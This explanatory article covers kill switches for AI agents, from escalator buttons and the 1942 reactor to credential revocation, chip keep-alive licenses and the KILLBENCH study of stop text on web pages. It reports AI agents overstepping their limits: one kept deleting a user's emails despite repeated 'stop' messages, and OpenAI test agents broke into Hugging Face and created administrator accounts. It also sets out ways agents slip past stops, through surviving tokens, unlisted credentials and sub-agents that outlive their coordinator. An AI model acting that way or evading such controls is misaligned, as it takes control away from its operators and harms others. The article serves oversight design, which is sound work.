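# Kill switches for AI systems: how they work, how sensitive to make them, and whether they govern

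## What a kill switch for an AI system is

A kill switch for an AI system is a mechanism, separate from the system's task, that halts the system while it runs or removes its ability to act. The idea comes from machinery and heavy industry, where people need a way to shut down a process faster than the normal procedure allows. It matters for AI because companies now let AI systems send payments, change files and run code, whereas earlier systems mostly produced text for people to read.

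The red button beside an escalator is the simplest emergency stop most people encounter, and even that can go wrong in two opposite ways. Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, uses it as his base case in *The Law of Stop* (2026), which describes a death at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes; the Albany Advertiser puts their number at more than a dozen. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. None of them pressed the marked stop button, which anyone may use without asking. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

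People can also press an emergency stop when there is no emergency. The stop takes effect at once, so it can throw riders off balance and injure them. (For routine halts, engineers use a "glide stop", which on Washington's Metro brought the steps to rest within 60 inches.) Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicize its buttons because it worried about pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider whose clothing had caught. Boston's authority responded to McCluskey's death with a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July 2026, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The Boston station WHDH (2026) reported that the person just ahead stopped it and that the trapped rider hurt a hand. The escalator had a button both times, but the two incidents can't show that the campaign worked,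 since the second rider had a companion a few steps away.

### Older emergency stops

An ordinary off switch shuts a machine down in a way that protects it. The designers of an emergency stop accept possible damage to the machine so that a panicking bystander can stop it in one movement. The international standard for emergency stops on machinery, which Perez cites, requires that a single human action override every other function.

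Dead-man's controls instead stop a machine when the operator lets go. They spread with electric trams and subway trains in the early twentieth century, when drivers began to work without a second person in the cab. The driver holds down a handle or pedal, and releasing it cuts the power and applies the brakes, so nobody has to notice the emergency or decide to stop.

The first nuclear reactor already combined several kinds of stop. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) describes the precautions at the University of Chicago on December 2, 1942, when Enrico Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining chain reaction in a pile of graphite and uranium under a sports stand. Cadmium rods limited the reaction by absorbing neutrons. One rod would enter the pile automatically if the reaction reached a preset level. George Weil worked another by hand. A weighted emergency rod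 hung on a rope tied to the balcony, where Norman Hilberry stood ready to cut the rope with an axe. If all the rods failed, three men on a platform above were to flood the pile with a cadmium solution.

At about 11:35 that morning, the automatic rod slammed into the pile. Nothing was wrong with the pile, but the team had set the rod's trip point too low. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, they made the mistake during a safety check a few minutes earlier. Fermi sent everyone to lunch. They reset the rod, reached a self-sustaining reaction in the afternoon, let it run for 28 minutes and shut it down with the emergency rod. The automatic stop intervened only once that day, and it was a false stop, meaning a stop with no emergency to justify it. It did little harm because an idle pile is not dangerous.

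Reactor operators still call a sudden shutdown a "scram". According to legend, the word is an acronym for the man with the axe, but the historian Thomas Wellock doubts this in *Putting the Axe to the 'Scram' Myth*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Hilberry heard the story only years later, at second hand. Warren Nyer, one of the men with the cadmium solution, remembered a colleague, Volney Wilson, wiring up a panel with a big red button. Wilson reportedly said "You scram out of here" when someone asked what you did after pressing it.

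Refineries and chemical plants now automate the whole chain with a safety instrumented system, in which sensors and control logic operate valves that bring the plant to a defined safe state when a reading crosses a limit. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji have these systems in mind as the predecessor of the AI kill switch in *AI Kill Switches*, their November 2026 guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The guide defines a kill switch as a means of rapidly shutting down processes that people believe are contributing to an ongoing harmful event. The word "believe" is important because whoever uses the switch will often be acting on a suspicion.

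### Why an agent needs a different kind of stop

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or machines, usually over many steps and without a person approving each one. It consists of a language model connected to ordinary software, and Perez points out that control lies in that connection. A model asked to send an email only produces a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the email. A kill switch can therefore work without acting on the model. If it revokes the program's password, closes its account or cuts its connection, the action fails whatever the model writes next.

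Using a kill switch is quite different from a chatbot declining to answer a question. A refusal is model output, and it comes before anything has happened in the world. A kill switch stops an agent partway through its work, when some steps are complete and others may be waiting in another company's queue. Stopping the agent doesn't reverse any of those steps.

A refusal also relies on the model's own judgment, which people have begun to doubt when they want to use a kill switch. TechTarget, a trade outlet for business technology, advised companies in November 2026 to keep the switch outside the agent's reasoning, arguing that an agent that can ignore a stop command will do so. That claim is too strong for agents in general, but the advice is sound without it, because a confused agent can't be relied on to carry out its own shutdown even when it is willing.

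### The five parts of a switch

Some experts dislike the word "switch". *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall's September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, quotes Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, who says that a factory really does have one big switch, while for AI the idea is more aspiration than reality. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, prefers to speak of "an ecosystem of actions", and the research engineer Dylan Baker calls the single switch reductive. They are right that AI in general has no single switch, though even an escalator's stop button works only if somebody notices a person in trouble and decides to press it.

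Every kill switch has five parts. The first is a monitor (a person, a rule or another model) that watches the system and produces a signal. The second is a threshold that sets how much evidence is enough to justify a stop. The third is someone or something with the authority to act on the signal. The fourth is the action that stops the system, and the fifth is the state of the system and everything that depends on it after the stop.

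| Part | Escalator button | Automatic rod, Chicago, 1942 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor | Whoever happens to be nearby | Instruments measuring the reaction |
| Threshold | Each rider's private judgment | A level set in advance |
| Authority | Anyone present | The mechanism itself |
| Stopping action | The steps halt at once | The rod enters the pile and absorbs neutrons |
| State left behind | A still staircase, possibly with fallen riders | An idle pile, ready to start again |

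At Davis station, the authority and the stopping action were both in place. The stop failed earlier, somewhere between people seeing McCluskey and deciding that it was up to them to act. In Chicago, the threshold was at fault and the other four parts worked. People who ask whether an AI system "has a kill switch" tend to be asking only about the stopping action, which was not the problem in either case.

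An invented example shows how the parts work on an agent. A furniture wholesaler has an agent that reads incoming invoices, matches them to orders and pays about 300 a day through the company's bank. One morning a criminal posing as nine suppliers sends the agent notices that their bank details have changed. The agent accepts all nine, overwrites the supplier records and begins to pay.

The monitor is a separate program that reads the bank's payment log and picks out payments to accounts the company has never paid before. It doesn't rely on the agent's own account of what it is doing, because the agent would report, without any intent to deceive, that it was paying suppliers. The monitor also detects only what its designers set it to check. If the criminal had inflated the amounts and left the account numbers alone, this monitor would have missed the fraud.

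Suppliers sometimes change banks, and new suppliers appear, so the monitor finds about three such payments on an ordinary day. The wholesaler has set the threshold at five within an hour. A threshold of one would halt the agent almost every day over legitimate payments, and a threshold of fifty would let most of a fraud through.

The fifth payment goes out at 10:40. The wholesaler has authorized the monitoring program to suspend the agent, but only the financial controller may let it resume or switch it off for good. The wholesaler could have divided this authority differently, and it is easy to divide it badly, because the person who sees the trouble often has no right to act on it. A clerk who had spotted one of the forged notices at 10:15 might have had nobody to tell. Perez describes how California dealt with the same gap in its oil refineries after a 2012 fire. Any employee may recommend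 a shutdown on safety grounds, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

The stopping action is to revoke the credential (the digital key) that the agent uses to log in to the bank. This takes effect in under a second. The model may keep composing payment requests, but the agent can no longer log in to submit them. TechTarget similarly suggests disabling a financial agent that misroutes transactions and blocking its access until staff have restored the last configuration known to be good.

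That last condition matters because even a switch that works as designed leaves problems for someone to fix. Three of the five payments have already left the bank. The other two are in a bank batch due to go at noon, and revoking the agent's key doesn't cancel it. The nine false account numbers are still in the supplier records, four of them not yet used, so if the controller simply switches the agent back on, or a clerk makes the payments by hand, more money goes to the criminal. The honest suppliers are still waiting to be paid.

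### Manual, automatic and keep-alive designs

The wholesaler's switch is automatic, so a rule trips it without human involvement. A manual switch, such as the escalator's button or Hilberry's axe, requires a person to decide to use it. A keep-alive design stops the system unless it keeps receiving a message. The dead-man's handle works this way. The invoice agent could too, if its bank credential expired every ten minutes unless the finance department's own system renewed it. Nitzberg proposes a much larger version to Hall, in which a mechanism built into data-center chips would stop them from operating unless a message arrived from the authorities every minute.

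The usual argument for automatic stops is speed, since an agent can make hundreds of payments in the time it takes a person to read an alert. TechTarget treats the manual button as a last resort for faults that the automatic responses miss. Nobody thought to write a rule for those faults, so a careful designer keeps a manual button alongside the automatic stops, as the Chicago team did.

Unlike other designs, a keep-alive switch stops the agent when the connection to the switch breaks, perhaps for no reason. With a red button, if the network fails between the button and the agent, the agent keeps running and the button no longer works. A designer who chooses keep-alive therefore accepts false stops to avoid missed stops (emergencies in which the stop comes too late or never) when communication is lost. Railways made the same choice long ago. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which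 Perez consulted, told a driver who ran over a warning detonator to stop, and to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

A keep-alive signal shows only that something is sending it. In January 2003, the driver of a train near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack at the controls. The train had a dead-man's pedal, but the weight of his slumped body appears to have held it down, and the train took a curve rated for 60 km/h at about 117 km/h. Seven people died, including the driver. Investigators also found marks suggesting that some drivers had been wedging the pedal with a signalling flag to rest their legs. Sydney's trains now also have a device that applies the brakes unless the driver keeps using the controls or responds to an alarm. An AI agent's renewal signal has the same weakness if a script sends it every ten minutes regardless of what the agent is doing.

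### Halting a run, withdrawing a model, pausing development

People use "kill switch" for stops that differ widely in scope. The wholesaler halted one agent's run on a single job. A developer can instead withdraw a model from all users, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did in June 2026. According to Perez, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, and the company withdrew both from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. A withdrawal affects every agent built on the model, including those that work properly, and Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader interventions may cause more collateral disruption.

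A kill switch, as defined here, acts on a running system, whether it halts one run or withdraws the model from all its users. A pause in AI development restrains the building of new models, but agents already at work carry on, including one that is paying forged invoices. Perez also points out that proposals about pace leave open how to stop a system already in operation. The public nevertheless hears about the two subjects together. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to pace the frontier of automated AI development, and Hall found that the kill switch came up repeatedly in September as company heads called for a slowdown.

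## Where a stop can act, from one agent to a data center

The furniture wholesaler stopped its invoice agent by revoking a bank credential. It could instead have ended the program that runs the agent, or asked the company hosting the model to refuse the agent's requests. In principle, somebody could have switched off the data center that houses the model. Feldgoise and colleagues call the places where a stop can act "intervention levels". Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people with the technical control to carry out a stop there, and they may work for neither the developer nor the user of the AI system. The wholesaler can act alone at the first three levels in the table below, but for most of the others it has to find the right company and persuade it to act.

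The speeds in the table are rough. They assume an owner who has already decided to act and knows which system to stop.

| Level | Who controls it | Speed | What may keep running | What else stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | Anyone who can message the agent | Seconds, or never | Everything, if the message has no effect | Nothing |
| Process | Whoever administers the computer | About a second | Sub-agents elsewhere, scheduled jobs, live credentials | Other work in the same process |
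| Credentials and tools | The company's identity administrator, or the owner of each account | Seconds, or until a token expires | The model, and actions through other accounts | Anything that shares the credential |
| Model's serving interface | The developer or cloud company hosting the model | The agent's next request | Ordinary software already at work, copies of the model elsewhere | From one agent up to every user of the model |
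| Network | The company's own engineers, cloud providers, internet carriers | Seconds in one company, far longer across many | Computation behind the cut | Every service on the blocked connections |
| Chip | The operator, or the holder of a licensing key | Seconds, or until a license expires | Agents on other chips | All work on the chip |
| Data center | The site's operator; a utility for the grid supply | Minutes for a willing operator | Copies in other buildings | Every customer in the building |

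The levels run roughly from narrow to broad, but an owner often has a choice of tools. Feldgoise and colleagues note that a network engineer can block one address or sever many connections, and that an operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data center. Before ordering a stop, someone has to find the source of the trouble, the least disruptive measure that would end it, and a way to reach the person who controls that measure. This could easily take longer than the stop itself.

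### Why a typed "stop" is not a kill switch

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest which emails to archive or delete. She told it to do nothing until she said so, but it began deleting emails anyway.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts and a screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that she had to kill the processes there. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue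 OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, says hundreds of emails were lost.

Yue blamed "compaction". A model can take in a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a summary. Her instruction to wait disappeared in that step. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox, and *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she called moving from there to her real inbox a "rookie mistake". Her diagnosis is plausible but incomplete. She had also tried to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her wondering whether she had missed one.

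Compaction explains why the agent started without permission, but not why the later messages failed. A typed message is more text for the model, so it works only if the software delivers it in time and the model gives it more weight than everything else in the conversation. The operating system can end the process regardless of what the model outputs.

A day or so later, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that recognized more phrases as stop commands, including "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, and "do not do that". The release notes don't mention Yue, but she had sent both messages. The phrase still has to stand alone, and the notes don't list "Stop don't do anything" among their examples. When ordinary code recognizes a phrase and aborts the run, typing it comes much closer to using a kill switch. But the user still has to remember the phrase, which is hard to do while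 watching her email disappear.

A stop button can have the same weakness as a typed message. When a user clicks "stop" on an agent in the workplace chat service Slack, Slack notifies the agent's application, which must then stop the work itself, according to Slack's *agent_session_stopped*. If the developer never wrote code to do this, the work continues.

Instructions from an impostor can also cause false stops. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the instructions of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A switch outside the agent's reasoning avoids this only if it checks who is giving the order.

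### Ending the process and revoking the keys

Killing the process worked for Yue because her agent ran on one computer that she could reach. On a company's servers, a supervising program often restarts any process that dies, so an administrator has to turn off automatic restarts too. The process may also have passed work to programs on other machines, and those programs keep running after it is killed.

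Revoking credentials, as the wholesaler did, works wherever the agent is running, but the delay depends on how the account checks the agent's identity. Many services issue a token, a digital pass that other systems accept until it expires. Okta, which sells identity software to companies, uses "kill switch" for a manual procedure in which an administrator disables the agent's record, its linked application and the server that authorizes it. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but the ones it already holds stay valid until they expire, unless the administrator revokes them too. If they aren't revoked, an agent with a fresh one-hour token could keep paying invoices for most of an hour after the administrator finishes the procedure.

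A company can also route all its agents' tool calls through one gateway and block them all there. MintMCP's *Operational controls* describes a single setting that rejects every tool call through the gateway for an entire organization, with no grace period. The administrator doesn't have to identify which agent to stop, but every other agent behind the gateway loses its tools too. The setting doesn't affect agents that connect directly with their own passwords.

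A harder problem with revoking credentials is that the agent may hold accounts or tokens that no human knows about, according to Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report. They already see signs of this in agents that acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators.

### Stopping a coordinator and leaving its workers

Suppose the wholesaler has grown, and a coordinating agent now starts and instructs three sub-agents. One reads invoices, another updates the supplier records, and the third makes payments. The forged notices arrive as before. At 10:40, the financial controller ends the coordinator's process and goes to tell her boss.

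The controller has stopped the coordinator, the one program that was keeping track of the others, but the sub-agents run on other servers. The paying agent already has a list of forty payments and a bank token that is valid until noon, so it keeps paying. At 10:52, an invoice arrives in the company mailbox, where a rule starts a new coordinator for each incoming invoice. The new coordinator reads the corrupted supplier records and assigns more work. At two the next morning, the company's scheduler runs a job that the first coordinator set up a week earlier to retry failed payments.

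Agent software handles part of this problem. According to OpenClaw's documentation, stopping a parent run also cancels its sub-agents and their sub-agents. But with some recovered runs, if the parent is already finishing when the stop order arrives, the software doesn't cancel the sub-agents. Cloudflare's *Sub-agents* describes a command that stops a sub-agent and everything below it at once. The sub-agent restarts with its stored data intact the next time the program calls it, so the command is useful for clearing a fault but won't keep a dangerous agent off.

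Stopping an agent is harder when it has delegated work to services run by other companies. MCP and A2A, two common protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other, both let one side ask the other to cancel a task. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) explains that these cancellations are cooperative, because no protocol can promise to undo remote work that has already advanced. The paper treats the other side's acknowledgment as evidence about that one task only. A complete stop also has to deal with everything else that resulted from the original permission, including descendants, rules that launch new work, and effects that outside services have already accepted.

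For the wholesaler, the first step is to revoke the bank token, because money is leaving. The next is to disable the mailbox rule and the nightly job, which would otherwise start new processes to replace any that were ended. Then the controller can end the coordinator and the sub-agents, clear their queues, and ask the bank which payments it has accepted. (What to do about those payments is a question of safe states and unfinished work.) Finally, someone has to watch the logs long enough to be sure nothing has started up again.

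An operator can stop distributed work only if she knows what is running. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that this requires reliable tracking of every process an agent has started or delegated. The systems that issue credentials and start processes should keep that record, because a list kept by the coordinator may be wrong for the same reason that somebody wants to stop the coordinator.

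A complete stop can also halt legitimate work, for example if the invoice-reading agent also serves the warehouse. *Authorization Revocation* proposes that such shared work should continue only after someone attaches it to a different permission that is still valid. That seems right in principle, though a company dealing with an ongoing fraud may prefer to stop the warehouse for an hour.

### The model's interface, and the products that block it

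An agent sends its model a request at nearly every step to choose its next action. Whoever runs the model's serving interface, which receives those requests, can refuse them, and the agent then can't continue. The block can cover one agent, one customer or everybody, as it did when Anthropic withdrew two models in June. It takes effect at the next request. It doesn't stop payments that ordinary software is already processing, and a developer can't use it against copies of the model on computers the developer doesn't control.

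Several products sold as kill switches in 2026 work at this level or at the level of credentials. The claims about them come from their vendors. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells one called Agent Kill Switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes it as blocking any credentials the agent needs, and quotes the company's claim that "The kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it."

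MuleSoft's product documentation, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describes a narrower action. The customer's agents reach their models through a gateway. One program flags suspicious traffic, and a person reviews the flags. If that person quarantines an agent, the gateway refuses its requests to the model. The person can lift the quarantine just as quickly.

The switch works only where the customer has installed it, and it matches agents by their exact identifiers. An agent with another route to a model would escape the block, and so presumably would a sub-agent with its own identifier. The company's assurance is believable for traffic that passes through the gateway, but it shouldn't persuade a customer who doesn't know whether all the traffic does.

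JetStream Security says in *JetStream Releases ‘AI Kill Switch’ to Shut Down Individual Agents* (2026) that its product can revoke a single agent's access permissions in seconds while the others keep running. The product relies on a map of what each agent may use and who is responsible for that agent, so it can be only as precise as the map.

The market is very new. In September 2026, a CrowdStrike representative told SiliconANGLE that the security company had no kill switch for rogue agents, at least in the form customers might expect. By early November, CrowdStrike (2026) had announced one that controls access to models and lays "the foundation" for containing agents. Vendors also use the name loosely. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) uses it for a feature that catches badly written rules when they keep launching agents on the same record, mainly so that customers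 don't pay for useless runs.

Blocking the network is a cruder alternative. A company can disconnect its own server in seconds, and an agent without a connection can't send payments or break into outside systems, although it may keep computing and damaging local files. Disconnecting a server against its owner's will is much harder. Colgan and colleagues point out that the authorities would have to reach many private carriers and exchanges, and that one missed path would leave the agent connected.

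### A keep-alive signal in the chip

Some researchers want a stop built into the specialized chips that run AI models. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches and limits on the connections between chips among the possible controls at data centers. One such kill switch is the keep-alive signal that Nitzberg suggested to Hall, which would require a message every minute. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a similar design in 2024 called an "operating license".

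The chip first needs a way to recognize a genuine message, usually a digital signature. The authority signs each message with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't create signatures. Each message must also include a date or a fresh random number supplied by the chip, so that the chip's owner can't record one valid message and replay it forever.

The chip also needs a clock that its owner can't tamper with, because someone who can freeze the clock can make a one-minute license last a year. All of this has to be located where neither the owner nor the chip's software can bypass it. Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist, but that the think tank considers them too weak to withstand a sophisticated attacker.

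The length of the license determines both how quickly a stop works and how long an outage the chip can survive. Suppose each message licenses a chip to run for a period L, and messages arrive at intervals of m. To stop the chip, the authority stops sending messages, and the chip halts when its last license expires, at most L later. A broken connection has the same effect, so the chip is sure to keep running only through outages shorter than about L − m.

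With a one-hour license renewed every five minutes, the network could fail for 55 minutes without stopping anything, but a dangerous agent could keep running for up to an hour after the decision to stop it. Nitzberg's version would cut that delay to about a minute, but it would also halt every chip that missed a single message, whatever the chip was doing. Even a connection that works 99.99 percent of the time is down for about 53 minutes a year.

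Someone who stole the key couldn't use it to shut down chips, but could sign messages that keep them running after the authority has stopped sending its own, causing a missed stop. An attacker who wants false stops doesn't need the key, because blocking the messages or disabling the servers that send them is enough. According to Slashdot's summary, a 2024 proposal for licensed chips warned that cybercriminals might target such a switch. Replacing a stolen key is also risky, because if the authority cancels it before every chip has accepted a new one, the remaining chips will shut down.

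Someone also has to control the kill switch. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, objected that users at home and abroad would worry about the US government shutting down their computing unilaterally, and that the added cost would make American chips less competitive. The first objection looks stronger since the government's order to Anthropic in June. It also affects whether the scheme could work, because buyers who distrust whoever controls the switch have a good reason to look for chips without one, and the Center for New American Security says that countries would have to coordinate to get the mechanism into every cutting-edge chip.

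Even a perfect version could not target a single agent. A chip often runs calculations for many customers at once, and the keep-alive signal does not identify which calculations belong to the agent that somebody wants to stop.

### Cutting the power

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." He is thinking of a company that controls the servers, knows which ones to turn off and wants to do it. Colgan and colleagues consider a different case, in which the company refuses or has lost control and the government has to act. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut power to an escaped AI system fast enough, and they expect that the realistic option would be going to court.

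A utility also can't shut down a data center's backup generators, as the operator can. It can only disconnect the line and wait for the fuel to run out. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages* describes an outage of this kind in Loudoun County, Virginia, where a fire knocked out a substation in the summer of 2025 and the data centers it served used backup power for several days.

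Colgan and colleagues list cutting off electricity as the last of their escalating responses because it is the least precise and most costly. In a building where many companies rent space, all of their machines may shut down along with the agent. The authorities also have to find the right building first. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so an agent could be at many more sites than the few large ones that could have trained its model. Most of the possible sites are smaller and harder to spot.

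## Stopping an agent that someone else runs

All the stops described so far depend on someone who controls the agent, its accounts or the machines it runs on. The target of an attack usually controls none of these. Suppose the criminal who sent the furniture wholesaler nine forged notices had used an agent to write them. The wholesaler couldn't end the agent's process or revoke its passwords. It could ask the company hosting the criminal's model to refuse the agent's requests if it knew which company that was, but it would have only the emails and the nine addresses they came from.

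The wholesaler can still block those addresses and warn its bank. This protects the wholesaler, but the agent can write to other companies. An external kill switch is a stop used by someone who neither runs the agent nor has access to its model. Hugging Face had to improvise one in July 2026.

### How Hugging Face stopped an attack of unknown origin

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Over the weekend of July 11, an intruder ran code on the servers that process those datasets, collected credentials and spread through several internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents.

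Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and it discovered the intrusion late, when several alerts turned out to be related. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes a longer account that Hugging Face released on July 27, says that several security tools produced alerts during the attack, but the alerts didn't get a high enough priority for anyone to connect them. The security team cut off network access on Monday, July 13. The intruder's last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC that day, and by then it had taken about 17,600 actions in four and a half days.

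Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the intruder in, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected servers. The agents were working partly from a machine that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, so Hugging Face also contacted Modal to get them locked out there.

Hugging Face did all this without knowing whose agents they were. It said in its disclosure that it couldn't tell which model the attacker was using, or whether a company was hosting it. The agents had sent their commands through public services, including text-sharing sites and datasets on Hugging Face's own platform, so there was no attacker's server to trace. Hugging Face could still cut off access by revoking keys, since a revoked key stops working no matter who holds it. But it couldn't ask anyone to switch the agents off, so they kept running.

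Some of the agents didn't realize that anyone had stopped them, but the lockout worked whether or not they did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' transcripts for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups. One agent attributed its error messages to an overloaded service and decided to wait until it recovered. Another told its fellow agents that a Hugging Face credential was no longer valid.

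The same investigation suggests that the defense may not deserve all the credit. Roughly 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. At around 01:30 on July 12, more than a day before the lockout, a large fraction of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, since so many stopped together and none had mentioned a shared deadline. The operator hadn't yet connected its agents with the attack, so this was presumably an accident.

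So the attack was already much weaker by the time Hugging Face shut it out. It was still active, and by noze's daily counts about 5,000 of the 17,600 actions fell on July 12 and 13. But the incident is poor evidence of how well a lockout would work against the full group, with its coordinators still running and looking for another way in.

### The operator's stop came a week later

OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that the agents were its own and that it had been testing their hacking abilities with some safeguards turned off. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and most on a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity before the two security teams were in contact.

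OpenAI could have stopped its agents all along, and it had warnings before the attack. In its August technical report, OpenAI describes an alert on June 27, two weeks before the attack, about suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to agents in an earlier run of the same hacking test, which were also leaving each other messages on an internal server. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity overwhelmed that server, and OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed the tests on July 7.

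On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents after a separate alert. On July 19, agents gained administrator access inside OpenAI's research environment, and a monitoring tool detected unusual activity. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. Perez writes that OpenAI traced the intrusion four days later, which is correct counting from the public disclosure, but it took a week counting from the lockout.

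Once OpenAI knew, it could take steps that Hugging Face couldn't. On July 20 it blocked the test from running, disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created and cut off outbound network access. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down everything running on that family of research models, and on July 25 it ended all training and use of the model involved. It then found another saved version from the same family still running with little traffic, and shut it down on July 29.

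OpenAI owned the models, the servers and the logs, and it still took nine days to find every running version, though nothing in its account suggests that the last one was doing any harm. Someone outside the company could not have found them all. Hugging Face could protect its own systems, but agents blocked from one target can try others, and these had already used other people's accounts on four services besides Hugging Face's.

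The two companies each held part of the evidence for days. If there had been a routine way for a victim to ask AI developers whether an attack matched anything in their logs, the operator might have stopped the agent much sooner. This would only help when the operator is a company that wants to stop its agent.

### Web pages that make an agent quit

Hugging Face stopped the agents by taking away their access. A defender might instead get an agent to give up its task using only text on the website the agent is attacking. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that measures how often this method works. A 2026 revision tests the method on more recent models.

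They distinguish internal kill switches from external ones. An internal switch changes the agent itself, through its training, its standing instructions or the software that runs it, and requires privileged access. An external switch acts only through the agent's surroundings, such as the web pages it reads. Attackers already use this route in prompt injection, where they hide instructions on a page to divert an agent from its owner's task. KILLBENCH tests whether a defender can use the same trick to halt an agent that is up to no good. (Revoking a stolen key is also an external stop, but KILLBENCH doesn't test that kind.)

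The benchmark gives web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests, disguised in ways that people commonly use to get around a model's refusals. In one, the user poses as a wedding planner desperate for leads and asks for every name, email address and phone number on a site. Other tasks include harassment, misinformation and scanning a site for security holes. The stopping text always appears on the second page the agent visits, and there are four versions of it:

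- a direct command to stop
- a legal warning that cites computer-misuse laws
- a string of characters that an algorithm optimized to trigger refusals
- AutoGuard, a hidden passage that an automated search selected for leading models to conclude that their task is illegitimate

The main measure, the halt rate, leaves out any task that the agent refuses before it sees the text. If an agent refuses 60 of 100 tasks before seeing the text, and stops as soon as it reads the text in 30 of the other 40, the halt rate is 75 percent.

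AutoGuard stopped one agent, a version of Grok-4.3 that could also see images of the pages, 98 percent of the time, but its average over all the agents was 47 percent. The direct command averaged 46 percent and the legal warning 23 percent, while the optimized string almost never worked. The rate also varied widely with the model behind the agent. Averaged over the four texts, it was 46 percent for GPT-5.2 and 9 percent for Gemma4, a smaller model from Google.

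An attacker who runs an agent can also instruct it in advance to ignore any stop signal on a web page, and one who knew of this defense would have good reason to. When Lee and colleagues gave agents such standing instructions, AutoGuard's rate fell to 16 percent and the direct command's to 8 percent. The method therefore looks more useful against careless misuse than against a determined attacker.

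The results for harmless agents are worse. The benchmark includes 250 legitimate tasks, which the researchers ran only with GPT-5.2. The table compares the results with those for harmful tasks on the same model. The halt rate in the table is a share of all harmful tasks, including those the model refused on its own, so it is lower than the main measure would be.

| Text on the page | Harmful tasks halted by the text | Legitimate tasks completed |
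| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 79% |
| Direct command | 53% | 1% |
| AutoGuard | 50% | 22% |
| Legal warning | 32% | 2% |
| Optimized string | 6% | 48% |

A shop that put the direct command on its pages would block almost every agent that customers sent to buy something, and would still let through many harmful agents. AutoGuard offers the best trade-off of the four because it prompts the model to judge its task instead of simply ordering it to stop. Even so, it reduced legitimate agents' successes by almost three quarters. Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only where an agent could do serious damage, such as payment pages or bulk downloads. That would limit false stops, although the text could still stop a customer's agent at the payment page.

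KILLBENCH measures whether an agent obeys the text once it has read it. In practice an agent may never open the page, or its software may remove the text, so the real rates would be lower. KILLBENCH ran each combination once and counted halted runs without checking how much harm the halts prevented. The results apply only to agents that browse the web.

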